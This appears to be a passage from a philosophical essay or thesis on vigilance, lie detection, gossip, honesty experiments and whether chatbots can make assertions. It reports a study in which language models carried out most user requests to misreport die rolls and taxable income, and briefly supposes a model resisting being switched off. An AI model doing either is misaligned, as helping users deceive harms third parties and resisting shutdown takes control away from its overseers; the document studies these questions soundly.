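Psychologists disagree about how often people make these checks. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, which suggested that people believe first and check later. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov repeated the experiment with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", this tendency disappeared.

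Vigilance also starts early. Children of 16 months notice when someone uses a familiar word for the wrong thing, and by two they often try to correct statements they think are false. By four, they can predict that a dishonest speaker will say something false.

### The dispute over whether vigilance keeps speakers honest

People are nonetheless bad at telling when someone is lying to them. Michaelian (2013), in *The evolution of testimony*, uses this to argue that vigilance does little to make communication reliable. He relies on the psychologist Aldert Vrij's survey of the research, which puts people's average accuracy at 54.25 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

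People are bad at spotting lies partly because they look for the wrong signs. In a study covering 75 countries, 64 percent of respondents said that liars look away. Vrij reviewed 46 studies that tested this. Five found that liars avert their gaze more than honest people, six found that they avert it less, and 35 found no relationship. Neither training nor experience in jobs such as policing seems to help much.

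Michaelian favors Timothy Levine's explanation that a few people lie so badly that almost everyone catches them, while the rest are practically undetectable. If half of all statements are lies, and listeners believe everything except the 8 percent of lies that are obvious, they will be right 54 percent of the time, which matches the observed rate.

A detection rate of 8 percent would be a weak deterrent by itself. Suppose a lie gains the speaker 3 and, if discovered, loses him 1 in every later round. He would have to expect about 38 later rounds for honesty to serve him as well as lying, compared with three if every lie were detected.

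Most of these experiments use strangers on video, but according to Michaelian, studies of close relationships don't show that people do better with those they know. Shieber, in *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, cites a review by Hartwig and Bond, which found that lies were about equally detectable across different settings, and whether or not the liars were students or strongly motivated. Shieber accepts that people are vigilant but denies that their vigilance reliably tracks the truth. For instance, Sperber and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged the trustworthiness of a face after a tenth of a second, and largely agreed with judgments made without a time limit. This shows that people look for signs of trustworthiness very quickly, but not that their judgments are right. Michaelian mentions that people tend to trust baby-faced adults more, for no apparent reason.

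If listeners catch so few lies, something else must explain why people can usually believe each other. Michaelian argues that most people rarely lie, because lying takes mental effort and may cause guilt even when nobody notices. A liar has to invent a consistent story, suppress the truth, and monitor both himself and his listener. Michaelian thinks this effort matters more than the guilt. That seems plausible for an invented alibi, but saying "sixty" instead of "fourteen" takes so little effort that it would hardly deter someone who would earn a commission from the lie.

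Sperber replied in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013) that speakers' honesty is itself, to a large extent, an effect of listeners' vigilance. The rarity of lies therefore doesn't show that vigilance is unimportant, just as a low number of burglaries at a shop with good locks doesn't show that the locks do nothing. Sperber and colleagues had already made the point briefly in 2010, and Reboul (2021), in *Truthfully Misleading*, says that vigilance both weeds out false information and deters people from trying to pass it on.

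Much of the dispute is about what counts as vigilance. Michaelian means the ability to spot a lie while someone is telling it. He accepts that lies often come out later, through physical evidence or other people, and that a known liar then struggles to be believed, but he calls this normal sensitivity to evidence. Sperber and colleagues include attention to a speaker's past accuracy, so on their definition a customer who remembers the false "sixty days" and doubts the assistant next time is being vigilant. The 54 percent figure shows that listeners can't detect lies from a speaker's manner. It doesn't measure how many lies they discover later, such as at the returns desk three weeks after the sale, and a speaker with a reputation has to worry about those discoveries.

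Researchers still disagree about how much honesty comes from within, but vigilant listeners may have helped shape even that inner honesty. *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* (2016) proposes that people evolved a wish to be good partners because others were choosing partners carefully. Someone who is honest only when he calculates that it benefits him will sometimes miscalculate. He may cheat because he wrongly thinks nobody is watching, and lose his place in the group. If others are also good at telling calculated honesty from genuine honesty, being honest is the surest way to look honest. On this account, people feel bad about undetected lies because of the pressure their ancestors faced to be honest.

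Speakers who fear punishment for lying may instead mislead people with true statements, which are harder to punish. Reboul gives the example of a parent who asks whether Peter has finished his homework and hears that "he has done some exercises". The parent concludes that Peter hasn't finished. If in fact he has done everything, the speaker can say that her words were true and that she never meant to suggest he hadn't finished.

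Sperber adds that a speaker caught in a lie rarely loses all his credibility. People go on believing spouses, friends and colleagues who have lied to them, though they may trust them a little less on some subjects. The liar may have had a special reason to mislead on one subject, so the lie is weak evidence about his honesty on others. He may also know things that nobody else can tell them.

### How gossip multiplies the cost of a lie

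One customer's distrust usually matters little to a dealer. Suppose he gains 3 by lying to a customer whose future business would have been worth 0.1 a month to him, and he cares only about the next three months. If she stops buying from him, he loses 0.3. But if she also tells nine other people who would each have brought him as much business, and they all believe her and stay away, he loses 3, which cancels his gain from the lie.

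Gossip about a liar lets people who have never met him treat him as if he had already lied to them. Lachmann and colleagues think this may be one reason speakers can keep each other honest, since the ability that lets people lie also lets them warn each other about liars. Gossip also reduces the advantage a liar gets from dealing with each person only once.

Even small children act on such hearsay. Mascaro and Sperber told three-year-olds that one puppet was kind and another was mean, and the children tended to prefer what the kind puppet told them. In a second experiment, they described a puppet as a "big liar" who always tells lies. The three-year-olds still tended to believe it, while children of four and over worked out that the opposite of what it said must be true. Michaelian points out that the children were warned in advance, so the experiments don't show that they can detect lies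 for themselves. The experiments are still relevant to gossip, which also warns listeners in advance.

Among adults, a good reputation can matter more than skill. Bird and Power studied hunting among the Martu, an Aboriginal people of Western Australia, and found that people most often chose to hunt with those who shared the most, rather than with the most skilled. A skilled hunter who kept the meat would presumably have found fewer partners.

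### What keeps gossip honest

Gossip, like other talk, is easy to produce whether or not it is true. A woman who says a dealer cheated her may have misread the contract, or her cousin may own a rival dealership.

Her listeners can check her as they would check the dealer. In a small group, people can compare what they have heard with their own dealings, and the gossiper has a reputation to protect too. Shared interests also encourage honesty. If two neighbors both need a reliable mechanic, the one who has found a bad mechanic gains nothing by misleading the other, and may want an honest tip in return. Gossip from a competing mechanic deserves more suspicion, for the same reason that head office discounts a biased manager's report.

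Cross-checking works only if the reports are independent. Suppose one dealer in ten is a cheat, and a customer has an 80 percent chance of complaining after dealing with a cheat and a 20 percent chance after dealing with an honest dealer. One complaint raises the probability that a dealer is a cheat from 10 to 31 percent. A second and a third, from customers with their own experience of him, raise it to 64 and then 88 percent. But if the second and third people are only repeating what the first one told them, the probability should stay at 31 percent.

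People often fail to make this adjustment, especially for reputations that spread far beyond those who know the person. Sperber and colleagues observe that many reputations survive only because they are widely accepted. Stories also change as people retell them. If each person passes a story on correctly nine times in ten, it has a 59 percent chance of surviving five retellings intact. Michaelian adds that people often forget who told them something, so a false rumor may do lasting damage to its victim while whoever started it escapes blame.

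For these reasons, gossip probably does more to keep a village shopkeeper honest than it does for a celebrity. Larger societies supplement gossip with institutions such as medical licensing, in which people who can judge a doctor's competence certify it for patients who can't.

### Vigilance toward a chatbot

A customer who reads "sixty days" in a chat window can't see the speaker's face or hear a voice, but she probably hasn't lost much, since people learn little from either. She loses more by no longer being able to infer competence from fluency. A person who speaks easily and precisely about consumer law has usually had to learn some, and Michaelian allows that complex speech may be one of the few costly signals in human conversation. But a language model can produce a polished paragraph about a nonexistent policy as easily as about a real one.

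Benevolence is also hard to judge. The customer can allow for a shop assistant's commission, but to make a similar allowance for the chatbot she would need to know what standing instructions the shop wrote for it, what documents the shop supplied and what the developer rewarded in training. Very few customers know any of this.

She can still check the content of the answer by comparing it with what she knows, asking for reasons, or following a link to the returns page. But people tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, which is when comparison helps least, and a model's reasons may be as unreliable as its answer. The link is more useful because it takes her to a different source. Sperber and colleagues noted in 2010 that people trusted Google's rankings without knowing how Google produced them, but only tentatively, and could still judge each page for themselves. They can't do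 that when a chatbot combines several pages into one answer without links.

If she opens the returns page and sees "fourteen days", she protects herself but doesn't deter the model from giving others the same answer. A human assistant who knew that customers usually checked would have less reason to lie, but a model with fixed weights doesn't become more careful when many of its users become suspicious. Their suspicion could still influence the shop or the developer, if either finds out about it and stands to lose money.

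She would also find it hard to judge how much trust to withdraw. When a neighbor gets a shop's policy wrong, she can guess from her experience of people whether he is careless, out of date or has something to gain, and which of his other statements to doubt. A chatbot may give the wrong date because of one old document and be right about everything else, or it may be unreliable about every shop. She can't tell which from a single wrong answer, and if she distrusted all chatbots equally, no shop would have a reason to offer a better one.

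Gossip works less well against chatbots than against shop assistants. Nobody overhears a customer's conversation with a chatbot, and pressing a feedback button informs the company but not the next customer. If she warns a friend, the friend may ask the same question, get the right answer and decide that she misread the screen. If the chatbot wrongly says "sixty" one time in twenty, a friend who asks once has a 95 percent chance of missing the error, and would have to ask 14 times to have a better than even chance of seeing it. A screenshot is stronger evidence than her word, but people are more likely to share a funny or shocking answer than a dull mistake about returns, so the errors that circulate may not reflect which errors are common. Public benchmarks, which put the same questions to many models, can replace some of this missing gossip.

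Asking another chatbot may not help much either. If both run on the same model or learned from the same outdated web page, their agreement is weak evidence, like that of two neighbors who heard a rumor from the same person.

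## How much human honesty depends on sanctions

A shop assistant who correctly says "fourteen days" may fear his manager, or he may dislike lying itself, which is the lying cost in Pei's model. He may also not want the customer to think he's a liar, even if she could do nothing about it.

This wish to look honest falls between the other two motives, because it depends on what other people believe but not on what they do to the speaker. Economists have tried to separate the three motives by making it impossible to catch a liar and then varying how much an onlooker could infer.

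### Honesty when nobody can catch a lie

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2012), in *Lies in Disguise*, asked people to roll a die in private and report the result, and paid them more for higher reports. Nobody could tell whether any one report was true. But an honest group would report each number about one time in six, so the researchers could estimate how much lying went on from the whole group's reports. About 20 percent of people new to the task lied as much as they could, and 39 percent were completely honest. The other two in five or so seem to have claimed a better roll than they got, but not the best one.

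Many researchers have since repeated the experiment with dice, coins and draws from an urn. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) pooled 90 such studies, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. About half the participants were students, and the rest included children, bankers and nuns. The average score was 0.234 on a scale where 0 means a group earned what honest people would earn and 1 means everybody claimed the best possible result.

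If a die roll pays $1 to $6, honest people would average $3.50, and people who always claimed the top payoff would get $6. A score of 0.234 means an average of about $4.09, so people gave up roughly three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

Higher stakes hardly changed this. The maximum gain from lying ranged from a few cents to $50, and each extra dollar changed the average score by at most 0.005. People who had to report repeatedly, up to 50 times in some studies, lied less than those who reported once. So neither fear of getting caught nor inexperience can explain most of the honesty in these experiments.

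The average doesn't show how many people lied. A score of 0.234 could come from a quarter of the group telling big lies or from nearly everyone exaggerating a little. The task also doesn't allow vague answers, because each participant has to give a number and knows whether it is true. A shop assistant can say "most of what we sell has sixty days" and tell himself that he hasn't lied, so people may be less honest at work than they are with dice. Still, the task does seem to reflect how people behave elsewhere, since Abeler and colleagues cite studies in which people who cheated at it were also more likely to dodge fares or misbehave at school.

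Lying about a die roll usually costs only the experimenter money, but in the sender–receiver game that Uri Gneezy introduced in 2005, a lie can cost another player money. The sender knows which of two options will earn the receiver more, and sends a true or false message about which it is. The choice is then made by the receiver, who can't retaliate because the game ends there. Gneezy found that senders lied more often when they had more to gain, and less often when the lie would cost the receiver more.

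A speaker who feared only punishment would ignore the listener's loss, since she couldn't punish him either way, and so would a speaker who felt the same discomfort at every lie. The dislike of lying therefore seems to include some concern about the damage. Oddly, in nearly a dozen of the pooled studies, a false report took money from another participant rather than from the experimenter, and people lied about as much. It may matter that Gneezy's senders were lying to the person they were harming.

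Findings on when people behave dishonestly are less consistent. *The truth about lies* (2019), a meta-analysis of 565 experiments that include both kinds of game, describes them as partly unclear and even contradictory.

### Being honest and looking honest

People who can't be caught lying may still worry about how a report looks. Abeler and colleagues tested this by making the same lie look more or less suspicious. Students drew a chip marked 4 or 10 from an envelope of 50, put it back, and were paid, in pounds, the number they wrote down. The envelope held 5 chips marked 10 for 146 students and 30 for another 328, which made a report of 10 look less suspicious in the second group.

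The researchers chose the group sizes so that about 131 people in each would draw a 4. In the group where 10s were rare, 80 people reported a 4, so about 39 percent of those who drew a 4 lied. In the group where 10s were common, 43 people reported a 4, so about 67 percent lied.

In both groups, a student who drew a 4 and wrote "10" told the same lie for the same £6, so the two groups would have lied equally often if people minded only the lie itself. But a 10 looked much more suspicious in the group where 10s were rare. Assuming that nobody lied to earn less, about 77 percent of the reported 10s were false in that group, compared with 31 percent in the group where 10s were common. People seem to have lied more readily when many honest people were giving the same answer.

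The result has other possible explanations. For example, people might dislike earning less than others, and more of the others will have earned £10 when 10s are common. Abeler and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which they led 340 students to expect different amounts of lying from others. One group thought 41 percent of earlier participants had reported a 10, and the other thought 62 percent had. The students who expected more 10s were, if anything, slightly less likely to report one themselves (49 percent against 55 percent). That difference could easily be due to chance, and the experiment was too small to detect an effect of less than about 15 percentage points, but it doesn't support the idea that people lie because they think others do.

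In a third experiment, 288 students drew a number from 1 to 10, again for payment in pounds. Some drew a chip in private, while for others a computer drew the number and recorded it. To avoid exposing anyone in the recorded group to punishment, Abeler and colleagues let these students sit wherever they liked, take their own coins from an envelope, and leave without signing anything or meeting the experimenter. The researchers could later see that someone at a particular desk had lied, but not who. These students still claimed considerably less than those who drew in private.

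Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel got similar results in 2018 when they varied the odds of a good draw and whether the experimenter could see it. The pooled data include 207 of their participants. *Observability and lying* (Gneezy, Parra and colleagues, 2021) also found that people cheated less when the experimenter could see the draw, but making the reports more anonymous had no effect on the average report. People apparently mind if somebody knows that a lie was told, but don't much mind whether that person knows who told it. This would be strange if they were protecting their reputation in the everyday sense, because people can't distrust a liar they can't identify.

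A wish to look honest can't be the only motive either. If it were, a person's own draw would make no difference to what she wanted to report, and in many such models everyone gives the same answer, which never happened in the pooled studies. The data ruled out all but two of the explanations that Abeler and colleagues tested, and both of those combine a dislike of lying with a wish to look honest.

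One of them fits the pooled die-roll results well with a simple formula. A participant's satisfaction with a report r is

r − 3 × (1 if the report is false, 0 if it is true) − θ × (share of people reporting r who are lying).

Here θ is how much a participant cares about looking honest, and it is spread evenly from 0 to 12 across participants. When everyone does what suits them best, 37 percent of reported sixes and 15 percent of reported fives are lies, and all lower reports are true.

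Suppose a participant rolls a 1, which is worth 1 to her if she reports it. Falsely reporting a six is worth 6 − 3 − 0.37θ, and falsely reporting a five is worth 5 − 3 − 0.15θ. If her θ is below about 4.5, she reports a six. If it is between 4.5 and 6.7, she reports a five, which pays less but looks less suspicious. If it is above 6.7, she tells the truth. This would explain why, in nearly all the die-roll studies, people reported the second-best number more often than expected by chance.

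The formula also gives a rough idea of how much each motive contributes. With both motives, the group gives up about 76 percent of the possible gain from lying. If nobody cared about appearances, everyone who rolled a 1 or a 2 would claim a 6, and the group would give up only about 40 percent. So the dislike of lying would account for a little over half of the forgone gain. This estimate is loose because it assumes that people who roll a 3 and don't care about appearances tell the truth, when lying and honesty are equally attractive to them. If they all lied, the 40 percent would fall to 20. Abeler and colleagues offer the formula as a demonstration, not as the best possible fit.

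Whether concern for appearances counts as a response to sanctions depends partly on the definition of a sanction. The experimenter had no way to punish the students who claimed a suspicious 10. But people may care about looking honest because, outside the laboratory, those who look dishonest lose friends and customers. If so, some of the honesty in these experiments is a habit that sanctions created elsewhere.

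### What a threat adds

In *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, Nyhan and Reifler (2014) studied state legislators in nine American states in the months before the November 2012 election. They sent a randomly chosen group a series of letters about the damage to their reputations and re-election chances if fact-checkers caught them making questionable statements. The legislators who got the letters then had a better record of accuracy than those who did not, judging by fact-checkers' ratings and public discussion of their statements.

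The letters made legislators think more about the risk of a bad rating, though most presumably knew already that one could hurt them. Of the three conditions for a reputational sanction, the letters increased sensitivity but left tracking unchanged, since they didn't increase the number of fact-checkers. Increasing tracking might help too. In *New at CJR*, Nyhan drew on the experiment to argue that fact-checkers should pay more attention to lower-level politicians.

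A better record doesn't necessarily mean more honesty, though. Legislators who responded to the letters by saying less or making vaguer claims would also give fact-checkers less to criticize. And because fact-checkers judge whether statements are accurate, the experiment can't show whether legislators stopped lying or started checking their figures.

Some listeners will pay to punish a liar. In one laboratory game, a sender sends a message, both players choose what to do, and the receiver can then spend her own money to punish or reward the sender. Receivers harmed by the sender's choice were more than twice as likely to punish him if he had deceived them. They were reacting to the lie as well as the loss, since an honest sender could leave them equally badly off. Lachmann and colleagues didn't explain why anyone would bother to punish liars, and this result partly fills that gap, since many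 people seem willing to do it even when they lose money.

The risk of exposure is sometimes enough to reduce deception, even without punishment. In a similar game, a 50 percent chance that the receiver would find out what the sender had done significantly reduced deception, at least when the sender stood to gain little and the receiver stood to lose a lot.

### When repeated dealings don't produce honesty

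*Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future* (Wilson and Vespa, 2020) tested whether people are more honest with someone they deal with repeatedly than with a stranger they will never meet again, and found something closer to the opposite. In experiments with single conversations, speakers usually reveal more than theory predicts. In the paper's repeated game, honest reporting was an equilibrium, yet play looked more like babbling, where messages carry no information.

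Wilson and Vespa trace the failure to how the players divided the benefits of honest advice. To see why this division matters, suppose an adviser tells a client each month whether to put her savings in his fund or leave them in the bank, and each is the better choice half the time. The client gets 1 for the right choice, 0 for the wrong one, and 0.6 either way if she splits the money. The adviser gets 1 if she puts everything in the fund, 0.5 if she splits it, and 0 if she leaves it all in the bank.

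| What happens each month | Client's average | Adviser's average |
|---|---|---|
| She ignores him and always splits the money | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| He is honest and she follows his advice exactly | 1 | 0.5 |
| He is honest, but she splits the money when he recommends the bank | 0.8 | 0.75 |

If she follows honest advice exactly, she keeps the whole benefit and he earns no more than he would if she ignored him, so he loses nothing by lying. But if she splits the money whenever he recommends the bank, they both do better than they would without communication, and her trust is worth 0.25 a month to him. Lying in a bad month gains him 0.5, so he will be honest if he expects at least two more months of her business.

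Wilson and Vespa call a payment of this kind an "information rent". Honest reporting emerged when players could coordinate on paying one. The result resembles the compromise between adviser and customer in Kivinen and Kuzmics's theory. It also suggests why repetition can make things worse at first. A client who thinks the adviser owes her honesty may see no reason to pay for it, and the adviser may withhold the truth until she does.

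Honesty is even harder to sustain when partners change. In another part of the experiment, players met as strangers. *Online Appendix to Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future* (Wilson and Vespa, 2019) proves that the threat of spreading distrust could not have kept everyone fully honest there in any simple equilibrium. Under that threat, each deceived listener would become distrustful toward the next speaker, and the distrust would spread through the group until it reached the original liar.

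People sometimes protect their credibility, as the leaders did in Cooper and colleagues' experiment. But a long relationship gives a speaker a reason to be honest only if he benefits from the listener's trust, and many pairs in Wilson and Vespa's experiment failed to arrange such a benefit.

### When a machine makes the report

People may be less reluctant to lie, or to look like liars, when a machine is involved. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites a finding by Cohn and colleagues that people cheat about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with another person. Dishonest people also preferred to deal with the machine. One explanation may be that people care less about looking honest to a machine.

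*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported, up to 60 cents. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others used one of three methods to instruct a simple program that reported for them.

| Who reports | What the participant does | Participants who were honest |
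|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reports each roll | 95% |
| A program that follows rules | Says which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Picks one of three sets of sample reports, ranging from honest to always six | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Sets a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In the first study, Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 people to these conditions. In a second study, with 801 people, those in the program conditions could choose to report for themselves instead. About half used the program, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

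Participants had no more reason to fear punishment when they used the dial than when they reported for themselves, so the difference must come from the other motives. Köbis and colleagues think that people find cheating easier when they don't have to spell it out. Someone who turns the dial toward profit never has to say that a two was a six, and can tell herself that she didn't know exactly what the program would do. That doesn't explain the fall from 95 to 75 percent, which the researchers hadn't expected, because a participant who writes rules has to specify every lie in advance. Perhaps part of the discomfort of lying comes from making the false statement oneself.

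The 15 percent figure probably exaggerates the change somewhat. The dial had seven settings, and Köbis and colleagues counted only "maximize accuracy" as honest, so a participant who moved the dial one notch from that setting counted as a partial cheat. The 95 percent figure is also high for such experiments. Only 39 percent of Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's participants were completely honest, but they rolled a real die in private, and people tend to be more honest when the roll appears on a screen.

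Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a large language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people were not clearly more likely to ask it of the model than of the person. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of requests to cheat as much as possible, in the die task and in a similar task about declaring income for tax, even though they lost money by refusing. The models carried out about 95 percent of these requests in the die task and 60 percent in the tax task.

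An employee's conscience can limit what his boss gets him to say, but a model needs training or instructions to set that limit. The study tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. A general reminder that dishonesty violates "fairness and integrity" made GPT-4 refuse most requests to cheat in the die task, but the other three still usually complied. A flat ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's own instructions, worked best, but a user who wanted the model to cheat would be unlikely to add one. These models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

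In a further experiment, people chose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred agents with a record of lying, whether human or machine, because the people choosing stood to profit from further lies. They were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

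## Speakers that cannot be shamed or excluded

People who lied about a private die roll were safe from punishment during the experiment, but they still had friends, jobs and reputations to lose outside it. Butlin and Viebahn conclude that a speaker with nothing to lose anywhere can't assert anything, true or false.

To assert something is to put it forward as true, as the neighbor does when he tells the woman that she has sixty days to return her heater. Someone who says the same words to test a microphone asserts nothing. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, the chatbot wasn't claiming anything when it wrote "sixty days" on the shop's website, so it neither lied nor made an honest mistake.

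### From sanctions to assertion

Butlin and Viebahn set two requirements for assertion. The speaker's output must have the function of describing the world, and those it deals with must be able to sanction it. The output of a model fresh from pretraining has no such function, since pretraining only teaches the model to continue text in a likely way. Further training for correctness may supply the function. The case against well-trained models therefore rests on sanctions:

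1. Norms govern assertion.
2. Those norms apply to a speaker only if the people it deals with can sanction it for breaking them.
3. A reputational sanction requires the three conditions described earlier: tracking, sensitivity and loss.
4. Current language models have no interests, so nothing can be bad for them.
5. Current language models therefore can't assert.

Many philosophers accept that norms govern assertion. Some think a person may assert only what she knows, while others think belief, good evidence or truth is enough. The argument depends only on there being some norm that a speaker can break.

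The claim that norms require sanctions is easier to doubt. Someone working through a chess problem alone can make an illegal move, even though nobody is there to object. Perhaps the rules apply to her because she understands them and intends to follow them. Williams and Bayne describe similar accounts of assertion. On such an account, a speaker with a conscience but no reputation could make assertions, and so could a model that understood the norms and committed itself to them.

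Butlin and Viebahn could reply that assertion, unlike solitary chess, gives someone else a claim on the speaker. The woman relied on her neighbor's word. She would get very little from a norm if she could do nothing when he broke it, not even believe him less next time.

Butlin and Viebahn accept that current chatbots meet some of the conditions for a reputational sanction. People can track how often a chatbot is right. Some chatbots may also be sensitive to their track record, since developers use human judgments of a model's answers to adjust its weights. (Whether such an adjustment could count as a punishment is a separate question.) But Butlin and Viebahn think that no current model meets the condition of loss.

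### People who are hard to punish

A man calls the police from a public telephone, says that a warehouse is full of stolen heaters, and hangs up. A dying woman in a hospital names the person who attacked her. Both are clearly asserting something, even though nobody can add the call to the man's record, and it will be too late for the woman to lose anything if the police find that she lied.

Someone who has no shame is less of a problem for the argument, because exclusion can still hurt him. He becomes poorer when customers stop buying from him, and lonelier when his neighbors stop inviting him. If he notices this and watches his words, he is sensitive to his reputation even if he feels no shame.

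A diplomat with immunity can lie about a car accident without fear of the local courts. But his hosts can stop believing him or expel him, and his own government can recall him. This shows that people can assert things without facing legal penalties, which is consistent with the argument as long as other sanctions remain.

Butlin and Viebahn require only that others be *capable* of sanctioning the speaker, not that a sanction be available at the time, so the caller and the dying woman don't refute their argument. A speed limit applies to a driver even when nobody will catch him, but not to a rock rolling down a hill. Likewise, the police could hold a false report against the caller if they traced him, and against the woman if she recovered.

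On this reading, the argument holds in both cases. The shop could keep a perfect record of everything its chatbot told customers and run the same chatbot for a hundred years, but the chatbot would still have nothing to lose if it has no interests.

An even looser requirement would be that the speaker belongs to a kind whose members others can usually sanction. This would cover a person who had stopped caring about anything. But it is hard to say what kind a chatbot belongs to. If the kind is "computer programs", the chatbot can't assert anything. If it is "things that answer customers' questions", the chatbot can, because most members are or were people, but so can the recorded message on a shop's telephone line. It would also be strange for a chatbot to be able to assert things because other members of its kind, such as shop assistants, can lose their jobs.

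Toddlers, who fail more than one of the three conditions, are harder to classify. A toddler asked what she did today might say "zoo!", and her parents will conclude that she went to the zoo, though she only partly understands what she is saying. The philosophers Green and Michel hold that asserting, like promising, is all or nothing. Williams and Bayne think that children learn to assert piece by piece, as they learn to walk, and call the early stage "proto-assertion".

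They put current chatbots in the same category. A chatbot can defend a claim, explain it, or withdraw it when someone shows it is wrong. It can also switch from stating facts to asking questions or telling a story. The self-calibrating thermometer that Butlin and Viebahn imagined can do none of this. Williams and Bayne suggest that if it could, and also had states resembling beliefs and intentions, people would be less sure in denying that it makes assertions.

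This seems to describe toddlers well, but it fits chatbots less closely. A toddler will care about her credibility within a few years, and adults correct her partly with that in mind, whereas nobody has shown that chatbots are developing any such concern.

### Could a bad record be bad for a model?

Developers withdraw old models, an online marketplace can delist a model, and users can leave for a competitor. All of this may hurt the company that sells the model, but it is less clear that it hurts the model itself.

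In a passage that Löhr quotes, Butlin and Viebahn discuss two early chatbots, Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow. People can tell these chatbots that their answers are bad, but "such systems do not have interests of their own".

Even if a model were conscious, a bad reputation wouldn't necessarily hurt it. A dog presumably suffers when its owner hits it, but it loses nothing merely because the neighbors stop treating its bark as a sign of burglars. A bad record would hurt a model only if the model cared about its credibility or something its credibility brings.

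Suppose a model loses most of its users and drops from a million chats a day to a thousand. The remaining chats run on the same weights and go much as they would have before. The loss could be bad for the model only if it had a stake in how many people it talks to, such as a wish to help as many as possible.

Another problem with withdrawal as a sanction is that it also happens to honest models. Developers replace most models when they have better ones. If a developer would withdraw a model on the same day whatever it told people, the model loses nothing by lying. Withdrawal could be a sanction only if false statements made it happen sooner and the model was worse off for the lost time.

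It is hard to tell from a model's behavior what it cares about. A model that tried to stop its developer from switching it off might care about continuing to exist, or it might resist only because it couldn't finish its task once it was off. Asking the model doesn't settle the question either, because training shapes what it says about itself. A model could deny having interests, or claim to have them, because its developer rewarded such answers.

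Philosophers disagree about how likely models are to have interests. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on how to reason about AI as a source of knowledge, Bell (2026) presumes that current systems have no genuine mental states but says that nobody can be certain. On functionalist theories, a state is a belief or a desire because of the role it plays, so a computer could in principle have one. Some philosophers think that present systems already have mental states.

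Williams and Bayne mention a finding that could support the more generous view. Todd and colleagues identified internal states in language models that correspond to tasks, such as translating a text into Spanish or finding the opposite of a word, and could start or interrupt a task by altering these states. Williams and Bayne think the states may play part of the role of intentions. But a state that makes a model translate doesn't show that the model cares whether the translation is good, and the loss condition seems to require that kind of caring.

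### Speaking for somebody else

If the chatbot has nothing to lose, we can look for a person or company behind it that does. The chatbot might then be a proxy speaker, which speaks on behalf of that person or company, and they are responsible for what it says. Williams and Bayne retell an example by the philosopher Philip Nickel, in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour. Although she says the words, he is making the request. Nickel thinks ultimate responsibility for artificial speech likewise lies "either with persons or companies, or with nobody at all".

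Green and Michel take a similar view of a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. They argue that the department implicitly endorses what the system writes. The shop's chatbot fits this description fairly well, because the shop chose to let it answer customers and can lose money if they stop believing the answers.

Williams and Bayne object that many chatbots have no one behind them in this sense. If the woman asked a general-purpose chatbot about the shop's returns policy, the shop wouldn't have authorized the answer and the developer might never have heard of the shop, so neither would be telling her that she had sixty days.

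They also draw on Butlin and Viebahn's distinction between a company spokesperson who reads out a prepared statement, and so only passes on the company's assertion, and one who answers questions in her own words. The second spokesperson makes assertions herself, about what the company believes, and reporters can hold it against her if she misrepresents it. A chatbot composes its own sentences, so it does more than read from a script. But if it resembles the second spokesperson, it must meet the usual requirements for assertion, which the proxy view was supposed to avoid.

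This may show only that a chatbot is a new sort of proxy. A shop could promise to honor whatever its chatbot tells customers, even if the law did not require it to. Customers would then have the shop's word for sentences that nobody at the shop had read, whether or not the chatbot was asserting anything.

People can also adopt a chatbot's words one text at a time, as when a manager asks a chatbot to draft a notice about returns, checks it, and puts it up under her own name. Benson-Tilsen (2025), in the online essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, argues against publishing generated text as if a person had written it. In Benson-Tilsen's view, people who assert something in public should stake some of their reputation on it, so that others can remember whom to believe about what, ask questions, and trace a claim to its source. If Carol calls Alice a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, it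 matters whether both of them are relying on Eve. Benson-Tilsen argues that no one stakes their reputation on generated text and that it has no author to question.

That is convincing when somebody posts a chatbot's answer unread and later blames the chatbot for the errors. It is less convincing for the manager, whose customers and staff can hold a mistake against her no matter who chose the words. Benson-Tilsen replies that anyone who had investigated the subject thoroughly could write something better. Perhaps the manager could, but her reputation is still at stake if she uses the chatbot's text instead.

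### The gap that proxies leave

Löhr accepts that a company is responsible for some of what its chatbot does. If a customer orders chocolate through Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, and receives socks, Amazon should apologize. But Löhr argues that other statements and promises by chatbots leave a "responsibility gap", in which people would normally look for someone to hold responsible but can find nobody who fits, usually because no human controlled or could have foreseen what happened.

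The term comes from Andreas Matthias, who in 2004 described an elevator that learns from the traffic in an office building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the elevator had changed its own settings since it left the factory, so nobody there could have predicted the delay.

Löhr's main example is a future version of Alexa that takes about a year to learn its owner's habits. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no fault and explain that the device is still learning. Amazon never promised a hot dinner, so it seems odd to blame the company, at least until the mistakes go on so long that the product counts as defective.

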